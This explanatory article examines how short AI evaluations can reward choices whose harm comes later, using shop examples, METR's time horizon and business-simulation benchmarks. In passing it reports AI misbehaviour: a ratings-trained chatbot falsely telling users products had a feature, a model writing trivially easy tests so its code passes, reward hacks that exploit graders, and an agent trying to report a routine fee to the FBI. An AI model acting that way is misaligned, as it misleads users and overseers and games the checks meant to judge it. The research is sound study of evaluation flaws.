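# Myopia in AI evaluation: how short tests can reward harmful choices, and how long-run outcomes can be measured

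## How the length of an evaluation changes which behaviour looks best

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a job, lets it act, and uses a rule to score the result. Developers use these scores to compare systems, decide which one to release, and steer training. If an evaluation stops before an action's bad effects appear, the score leaves them out, and a system that does damage later can score higher than one that does none. An evaluation with this flaw is *myopic*, or short-sighted.

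The flaw matters most for *agents*, which are AI systems that work through a job over many steps. They are usually language models with access to tools, and each step they take changes the starting point for the next. A chatbot's answer to a geography question has little lasting effect, but an agent that buys stock for a shop changes the shop's inventory and debts, and may lose it customers.

### The parts of an evaluation

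Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a *grader* is the logic that scores an attempt, and the *outcome* is the final state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent has to book a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, whatever the agent told the customer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every system.

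An *episode* is one complete run of a test, from its starting state to the point where it is scored. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences count, in steps or in days. The *cut-off* is the moment the evaluation stops counting consequences. In the flight example, the cut-off comes when the agent finishes, so a booking that the airline cancels a week later still passes.

The *scoring rule* is the formula that turns the events of an episode into a number. The simplest one adds up. If the agent earns a reward r(t) at step t, its total up to a cut-off H is

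G(H) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H).

The sum excludes all rewards after step H. Other rules give later rewards less weight (discounting) or add a final amount for the value of what the agent leaves behind (a terminal value), but the plain sum is enough to show the problem.

### Two shops

Suppose two agents each run a shop. Agent A buys too little stock. This ties up less money and creates less waste, so the shop earns 10 a day for the first 30 days. By then customers have found the shelves empty too often and gone elsewhere, and from day 31 the shop earns 4 a day. Agent B keeps its shelves full and earns 7 a day throughout.

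| Cut-off | Total for A | Total for B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 300 | 210 | A |
| Day 45 | 360 | 315 | A |
| Day 60 | 420 | 420 | level |
| Day 90 | 540 | 630 | B |

After day 30, A's total is 300 + 4(H − 30) and B's is 7H. The two are equal when H is 60. Any cut-off before day 60 therefore ranks A first, even though A does worse than B every day from day 31 onwards. A *rank reversal* is a change in the order of two systems as the cut-off moves.

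In the row for day 45, the total still favours A, even though the test has included fifteen days of lower earnings. A built up a lead of 90 in the first month and then loses it at 3 a day, so the lead takes another month to disappear. If the shop had kept more of its customers and earned 6 a day instead of 4, the lead would have shrunk by only 1 a day and the totals would have met on day 120. The length a test needs therefore depends on when the harm begins, how large the early lead is and how fast it shrinks, and an evaluator rarely knows any of these beforehand.

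The scoring rule also affects how early the trouble is noticed. Someone comparing each day's takings, rather than adding them up, would see it on day 31, but someone who checked the shelves might see it coming on day 10.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests language models as buyers for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each run lasts 90 days and is scored once, at the end, on the change in the value of the business. In the runs where customers are sensitive to shortages, restaurants and caterers that receive less than they ordered later order less. Three weeks of 10 per cent shortfalls reduced their volume by two-thirds. The sales records also miss part of the damage from empty shelves, because they contain no entry for a shopper who left without buying. The nine models studied in detail all bought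 less produce than a simple fixed buying rule, by 5 to 42 per cent in weight, and the runs that bought less earned less.

So current models do understock, and over a full quarter this costs them profit. It is harder to say how often delayed costs of this size occur in real commerce, because Bansal and his co-authors wrote the customer-loss rule themselves and kept only mechanisms that did measurable damage to profit. They dropped one candidate, in which walk-in shoppers reacted instead of account customers, because it cost a median of only 0.06 per cent of revenue.

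### A short-sighted test, a short-sighted agent and a long task

People discussing "long-horizon" AI tend to confuse three things: a test that stops too early, an agent that neglects the future, and a task that takes a lot of work.

A *myopic evaluation* stops before consequences that would change its result. This can happen even when no agent is being evaluated. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from neural network training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments, and some automated methods choose it by checking how low the error is after a short stretch of training. That check favours small adjustments, which reduce the error at once by damping random jitter along directions in which the error changes steeply.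 But small adjustments barely move the network along the shallow directions, where most of the remaining progress lies. Larger adjustments that taper off later look worse at first but end with a lower error. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the methods examined in the paper chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, entirely because the check stopped too early.

A *myopic agent* gives too little weight to later consequences, judged by the goal its developers gave it. If the owner asks agent A for the highest profit over 90 days and it understocks even though it could have foreseen the loss of customers, A is myopic, and a 90-day test will show this. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is equivalent to using a horizon of one step, or to multiplying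 all later rewards by zero.

Some researchers deliberately train agents to optimise each step only for its own reward. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training, which optimises reward across both steps, taught the model to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. Optimising each step separately removed the incentive to do this. An overseer adds to each reward an estimate of how much the step will help later, so the agent can still learn behaviour that is useful in the long run.

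A *long task* is one that takes a lot of connected work. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an agent will complete about half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how far ahead consequences count, or how long an agent can run unattended (agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do). On METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system is a long task if each repair uncovers a fault that makes sense only in the light of earlier attempts. Even then, the evaluation can be myopic if grading stops once the program runs and the repair causes trouble the following month.

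Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and compounding errors can produce this pattern even in an agent that thinks ahead. An agent that gets each stage right 95 per cent of the time will complete twenty stages in a row only about 36 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmarks calculate this kind of prediction from short, matched stages before anyone describes a failure as long-horizon. Its "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success on the whole task. If the agent in the example finished 18 per cent of its runs, half the predicted share, the residual would be about 0.69. That would show that something beyond the chosen baseline was going wrong in the full run, but identifying the cause would take further experiments.

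### Long tests that stop too early, and short ones that don't

A long test can still reward short-sighted choices. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and scored them only on their cash at the end. Claude Fable 5 finished first with $12.6 million, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished second with $11.3 million, about 10 per cent less. But GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420, while Claude Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week. The scores were close even though Claude Fable 5's company was in a much better position to keep earning after day 500.

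These two would probably rank in the same order at a later cut-off, since the company with customers was already ahead. But if that company had finished with $11 million, it would have ranked below a company with no business left. Chen and colleagues did not run the simulation past day 500, so the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol was not necessarily myopic, because the scoring rule counted only cash on day 500, and an agent trying to maximise that has good reason to spend nothing on customers who will pay after that day.

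On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through, but its best completed run ended with about $33,000. If the test had stopped near that peak, GPT-5.5 would have had one of the stronger results in the field.

A short test is sometimes enough to show which behaviour is best. If agent A had kept its customers and gone on earning 10 a day, a one-day test would have given the right answer, and 89 more days would have added nothing. Likewise, the answer to a sum can be checked as soon as it is written down. Wu and his co-authors proved something similar for simplified versions of their problem. When the training signal contains no noise, or when both the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction, the setting that looks best one step ahead is also the best over the whole run. The bias appears only when noise and uneven curvature occur together, because only then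 does an immediate gain reduce later progress. They also point out that some applications train for only a few steps, and for those a short test measures what matters.

Short tests are also cheaper. One 90-day run of the wholesale simulation with GPT-6 Astra cost $213 at list prices, and the full benchmark requires 54 runs per model. Methods that tune a learning rate need thousands of trial runs, so their designers cut each one short. An evaluator needs to run a test long enough for any drawbacks that would change the ranking to appear, but extra length wastes money if there are no such drawbacks.

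### How a myopic score spreads

A wrong ranking does harm when developers act on it, which they do in two ways. The simpler is selection, where they use the ranking to choose a model or agent. Anthropic notes that when a new model comes out, teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Upgrading that quickly also means acting quickly on any flaw in the score. A company that compares the two shop agents over 30 days will install A, perhaps in hundreds of shops, and each shop will begin to lose customers about a month later.

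Selection picks the best-scoring behaviour among those on offer, but training can also produce behaviour that no candidate showed before. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviours, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. Any score that a computer can calculate can serve as the reward. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, says of benchmarks that anything that can be graded automatically can become a training environment. If the score stops early, training can produce new ways of delaying harmful effects until after the cut-off.

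*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a small experiment with shopping advice. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the user, played by a second language model, had to rely on what the chatbot said. After the conversation, the user chose a product or none, then rated the service before learning whether the product met its needs. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. They separately scored how well the user had done: −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

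As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the user's real benefit fell below zero, so on average the user would have done better to leave without buying. In one exchange, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none of the three did. The researchers then delayed the judgement until the user had seen a simulated result of the purchase, and satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The users in training were simulated, but Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, who did better with the chatbot from the second kind of training. The pattern in the first kind of training resembled that of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

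To improve a model for their wholesale simulation, Bansal and colleagues began with a single skill, restocking onions, and rewarded each morning's decision on its own. The reward rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other businesses. Large onion orders met storage limits, and in early prototypes the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter. Money spent on onions also couldn't be spent on other products, since all products share one pool of cash. The failure came partly from scoring only one of about twenty products, and partly from delay, because stock bought today spoils or drops in price days later. The researchers then scored whole continuations of the simulation up to the last day, so the profit used as the reward included refusal fees and spoilage.

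### Three responses

People who agree that short tests can reward harmful choices disagree about the remedy. Some would keep tests short but check the work more thoroughly, trusting a careful inspector to notice problems such as empty shelves on day 10. Others build simulations that run long enough for delayed harm to appear, and still others would wait and measure what happens to the people who use a system. They disagree about three factual questions: whether short and long tests really rank systems differently, whether an agent that does badly late in a run is short-sighted or fails for some other reason, and whether code that passes its tests today makes later work harder. They also disagree about test design, such as how a score should count what happens after the test ends and whether an early measurement can stand in for a late outcome. Another concern is that an agent scored on long-run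 results may learn to get them by misconduct.

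## The case for short tests with thorough checks

People who favour short tests can accept that some tests stop too early. They argue that long tests are expensive and noisy and make failures hard to trace, while a careful inspection at the end of a short test often reveals a flaw, such as the shop's empty shelves on day 10, before it does any damage.

### Repetition and error bars

Two runs of the same test rarely end with the same score, because simulated customers vary and so do a language model's answers. Evaluators therefore average several runs. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of s (a measure of how widely they spread), the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

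SE = s / √n.

Suppose profits over 90 days have a standard deviation of $3,000. The average of four runs then has a standard error of $1,500, and the average of sixteen has a standard error of $750. One run of the wholesale simulation cost $213, so the twelve extra runs add about $2,560 for each model. Comparing two agents requires more runs for the same precision, since both averages contain error. With four runs each, the standard error of the difference is about $2,100, so an agent whose true average profit is $2,000 higher will have the lower measured average about one time in six.

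This happens because luck in a business carries over from day to day, not because of length alone. A bad delivery in the first week leaves less money for the second, so a 90-day run can be closer to one observation than to 90. If each day's luck were independent and added up, a steady difference between two agents would grow faster than the noise, and longer runs would help distinguish them.

An evaluator can run far more attempts at a short pass-or-fail test than at a long one. An 80 per cent pass rate over 1,000 independent attempts has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but broken infrastructure and checking extend the work to a week or two.

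Repeating the same task has limited value, however. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt at a task the agent always passes adds almost no information, so the evaluator needs many different tasks. Because building tasks and timing people on them is so expensive, one of the original METR study's main authors writes, "we did the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result". For most of the longer tasks, the human time is estimated rather than measured.

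### Finding the cause

When an agent fails a test of five actions, a reviewer can read all five to find the mistake. This is harder in a run of several hundred actions, where a loss on the last day may result from a purchase in the second week. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures how well language models find the faulty steps in records of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points at judging individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points at finding the first error. Long records may also come from harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

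Short checks can also be run during a long job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) proposes a system that divides the job into a sequence of small changes and audits each one independently, which separates doing the work from deciding whether it is complete. In a shop, that would mean checking each order and delivery without waiting to see the quarter's profit.

Thorough checking takes human time too. METR searches its runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grader without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

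### Small gains that compound

A short test can also indicate how an agent will do on long work. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 100 steps without error about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. A small gain of 0.9 percentage points on a one-step test therefore more than doubles the success rate on the 100-step task.

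Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate at each step would complete a 69-step task half the time, and 99.9 per cent accuracy would extend that to 693 steps. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

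A short test has to measure accuracy precisely to predict how an agent will perform on long tasks. If an agent passes 990 of 1,000 one-step tests, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 98.4 to 99.6 per cent. If errors are independent, an agent at the low end has an even chance of completing about 43 steps without a mistake, and an agent at the high end has the same chance of completing about 173. In its note on limitations, METR estimates that measuring 99 per cent reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The tasks must also be sound, because if 2 per cent were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent.

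Sinha and his co-authors tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, 86 per cent of the runs would have had no errors by then.

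Accuracy therefore fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models stayed more accurate with a long record, but errors in it still affected them. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

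These results weaken the simplest version of the argument for short tests. A one-step test from a clean start gave most of the models nearly the same score, although some could keep going much longer than others. But the experiment that found the cause was also short. It put the model at turn 100 with a prepared history and scored its next answer, so an evaluator who knows which late situations matter can test them without running the earlier turns.

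In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These models all date from 2025. The researchers regard success on their task as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Real tasks offer many possible actions, and an agent can often undo a mistake.

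*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) studies the same question with a chain of 196 tool calls, each of which depends on earlier ones. The chain computes MD5, a standard algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, and a computer can check the result bit by bit. To reduce arithmetic errors, the method asks for each basic operation several times and keeps the most common answer. This could help because, by the formula, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step would complete all 196 steps only 14 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three independent answers at every step would raise accuracy to 99.97 per cent per step and the chance of finishing to 94 per cent. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from voting, but they voted on the answer to a whole turn, by which point mistakes may already have built up.

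Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent is perfect on half of its jobs and 98 per cent accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99 per cent, so the formula predicts that it will finish 37 per cent of its 100-step jobs, but it finishes 57 per cent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

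### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses many separate tasks to describe how much work an agent can do. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The formulas in METR (2026), a note on the modelling assumptions, imply that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

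P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is three hours if β is 1 and h is 12 hours.

This calculation counts time only as human labour, and the score excludes anything that happens after grading. The tasks also leave out much of what produces delayed harm. Witkin's critique of the measure, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are punishing. The tasks contain nobody who could react to an agent's choices as the shop's customers did.

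The measure has become less precise as agents have improved. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR's latest update, from November 2026, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful,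 but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

Reanalyses of the earlier data support the trend more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes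 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### When a shorter planning horizon works better

Theory also offers some support for short horizons when an agent has limited data. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that use such data to estimate how their world works and then plan with that estimate. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the agent looks. The agent multiplies each future reward by γ once for every step until it arrives. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, while with γ at 0.6, a reward only ten steps away keeps 0.6 per cent.

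The researchers judged every plan with a discount factor of 0.99 but let the agent plan with a smaller one. When data were scarce, the shorter-sighted plans often earned more. An agent that looks far ahead effectively chooses among more plans, so it has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of a fluke in its data. In a world with 10 situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible plans. With a discount factor of 0 and no tied rewards, the same plan is best wherever the actions lead. With a discount factor close enough to 1, any of at least 256 plans could be best, depending on where the actions lead.

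Their second theorem sets an upper limit on the loss, which is the most that the agent's plan can fall short of the best plan from any starting point. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n].

In this formula, γ* is the discount factor used for judging, R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, N is the number of plans that could be best at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ equals γ*. The second term comes from errors in the estimated model of the world. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ usually lies between 0 and γ* and rises with n.

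Experiments on 1,000 randomly generated worlds matched this prediction. The best γ rose as the agent received more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with the largest data sets. If the agent knows its world exactly, the second term disappears and the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computing time. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines how much the agent can lose by using a shorter horizon in that case.

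Jiang and colleagues shortened only the planning. They still judged the plans over the long horizon, which is how they knew that the shorter-sighted plans were better. Their result therefore doesn't justify shortening evaluations, even though an evaluator with only a few long runs also has little data. They also warn that a myopic plan may look good when someone checks it against a model of the world estimated from a small sample. The theorem doesn't bear on the safety argument for training agents on short-term rewards either, because that argument is about the behaviour that a reward encourages.

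### What a check leaves out

A check finds only the kinds of fault that its author thought to look for. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on an automatic score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need for automatic scoring also biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messier ones that make up real work. Adding more tasks of the same kind will narrow the error bars without correcting that bias.

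Checking every step doesn't solve the problem if every check leaves out the same harm. In the wholesale simulation, the researchers scored the onion order every morning, and profit over the quarter still fell. Evaluators can add a check for each fault, as programmers write a test for a bug they have just fixed, but only after someone discovers the fault. The inspector on day 10 can see that the shelves are empty. To know how much that matters, the inspector also needs to know how many customers will leave and how long they will stay away, which the inspector can't learn from the shelves.

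## The case for long simulations with delayed costs

Another way to measure the cost of empty shelves is to simulate the business for long enough that customers react to them. The simulated customers follow rules about when to complain, order less or leave, so an evaluator can read the cost from the accounts. The agent starts each day with the stock, debts and reputation it had at the end of the day before, and its score depends on how the business is doing when the simulation ends.

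Chen and colleagues, who built the software-company simulation CEO-BENCH, argue that most tests of agents give the agent a clear goal, a short time to act and quick feedback. High scores on such tests are weak evidence that an agent can divide a limited budget before it knows the results of its last decision. He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, add that running a business often means accepting a worse result now in the hope of a better one later. A test that ends before the later result arrives measures only the loss.

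With a simulation, the evaluator also doesn't have to predict every fault in advance. If an agent annoys its customers in an unusual way, sales fall and the score drops, even if nobody wrote a check for that behaviour. But this works only if the simulation has a rule that links the behaviour to sales.

### What the simulated world needs

The simulated world needs a state that carries over from day to day, such as cash, stock and customers' opinions, because otherwise a bad decision can't do harm later. Some costs have to arrive late, or a short test would work just as well. Some facts, such as whether customers are satisfied, have to stay hidden so that the agent must infer them from indirect signs. Money or time has to be limited, so that spending it on one thing rules out another. The agent also has to be able to fail, and in most of these simulations the run ends if the business can't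 pay its bills.

He and colleagues write this down as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. At step t the world is in a state s(t), of which the agent sees only a part, and the agent chooses an action a(t). A fixed rule T then produces the next state:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)).

The reward at each step is the change in the company's funds, f(t) − f(t−1). Over a run of H steps, these changes add up to f(H) − f(0), because the intermediate terms cancel. Scoring an agent on its final cash is therefore the same as adding up its daily rewards up to the cut-off.

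### From the first vending machine to the second

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It searched the internet for wholesalers, ordered by email, waited a few days for delivery, and then told a helper program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Demand depended on price, weather, season and day of the week. Each job is easy on its own, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could keep doing them all for months.

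The models available then could not do so reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth over five runs, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, finished with $844. On average, all the models eventually stopped selling, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so after 102 days.

The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. The models often treated the error as a disaster, where a person would have waited or checked the storeroom again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary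 text instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

The timing of the models' failures doesn't suggest that limited memory caused them. Each model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the day memory filled and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, a larger memory made the results worse.

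These failures come from models that are now long out of date, and they show more about staying on track than about delayed costs. He and colleagues point out that most consequences in the vending machine business come quickly, as when an agent sets a bad price and sees sales fall the next day. The original test also stopped after 2,000 messages, whatever the simulated date. Agents that used more commands per day reached this limit after fewer simulated days, so their scores covered shorter periods of business.

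*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, fixes the length at one simulated year and makes the environment more hostile. Some suppliers charge unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they advertised, and honest suppliers bargain hard too. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. An agent that relies on a single cheap supplier may do well for months before that supplier disappears, which is a truer delayed cost than anything in the first version. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

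In September 2026 the top of the leaderboard, averaged over five runs per model, stood as follows.

| Model | Final balance | Reported ± |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |

How reliable these rankings are depends on what the ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations of single runs, the standard error of each average is smaller by a factor of √5, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about four times the standard error of the difference. If they are standard errors, the lead is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but less secure. Either way, the $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is far too small to rank one above the other with five runs each.

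The best models no longer break down during the simulated year. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of decline, and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. It is still unclear how much of the remaining difference between them comes from foresight. Chen and colleagues compared the two simulations and observed that in Vending-Bench 2, an agent that has found workable suppliers and products can accumulate profits fairly steadily by restocking and selling.

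### Five hundred days at a software company

CEO-BENCH makes early spending harder to avoid. Its simulated software company, NovaMind, sells subscriptions but starts with no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, placing advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large clients, and it can search a company database of 19 tables. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week. At the start of the next week, the researchers clear its record of past actions, leaving only its instructions and its own file of notes.

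Most spending reduces cash immediately, while the returns come later, if at all. Some decisions bring in money before they do harm.

| Decision | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise for customers | Costs money | Subscription payments on billing days |
| Start a research project | Costs money | An uncertain gain in quality when the project finishes |
| Spend more on support | Costs money | Fewer open complaints and better relations with customers |
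| Show more adverts inside the product | Brings in money every day | Lower quality in customers' eyes, and more cancellations |
| Cut customers' usage quotas | Saves computing costs | Lower quality in customers' eyes, and more cancellations |

The harm builds up through several linked rules. Each day the simulator works out D(t), the quality a customer experiences minus the quality that customer expects for the price. It then blends this with the customer's satisfaction from the day before:

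S(t) = λ × S(t−1) + (1 − λ) × D(t).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly opinions change. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent makes a cut that permanently lowers quality by 10 points. The customer's satisfaction falls by only 1 point on the first day, but it is down by 6.5 points after ten days and 9.6 after thirty.

Dissatisfied customers lower the company's reputation within their customer group, of which there are 26, and part of the damage spreads to related groups. Reputation in turn affects growth. In simplified form,

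new prospects = reputation × market conditions × (leads from advertising + referrals from customers).

If reputation falls by a fifth, the same advertising budget brings in a fifth fewer prospects. Existing customers review their subscriptions every 30 days, on their billing day, and cancel if no plan is good enough for its price. Customers who leave also stop referring others. A cut in quality can therefore look like a pure saving for weeks. When revenue does fall, the agent has to connect the fall to a decision it made a month or two earlier. The agent never sees customer satisfaction directly, so it has to infer it from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network.

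Meanwhile, competitors keep raising customers' expectations and copying the agent's improvements. They copy general improvements faster than those aimed at a particular group of customers. An agent therefore can't secure its position by investing only once.

Judging Claude Fable 5's best run by its early results would have been misleading. Its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days as the model spent money on customer acquisition, development and computing capacity, but it finished with the highest final cash balance of any run by any model.

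### Results over all the runs

The headline figures for CEO-BENCH come from each model's best run. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived | Cash at end of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 | $2.40 million |
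| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | 500 | $44,000 |

Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three companies failed around day 190. With bankruptcies counted as zero, the model's final cash averaged about $3.8 million, but none of its companies ended near that amount. The three models that never went bankrupt all lost most of their starting money. An owner might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol only if they could afford several attempts, so the best run's result alone leaves out information that matters to that choice.

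Three runs are also too few to measure reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent for its chance of bankruptcy. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so they show how models fare in only one market.

Some of the failures came late. The average survival times imply that Claude Fable 5's failed company lasted until about day 385, and Claude Sonnet 5's until about day 412. A one-year simulation would have recorded both as survivors.

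Length is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, no model they tested finished with more than it started with. The software around a model also affects its performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex than in the researchers' own minimal setup, because they took fewer actions per simulated day.

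### The program that beat every model

A *reference policy* is a fixed, non-AI strategy whose score is used for comparison with other scores. The one in CEO-BENCH sets its prices at the start and never changes them. It focuses on a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates. It finished with $15.76 million, more than any model.

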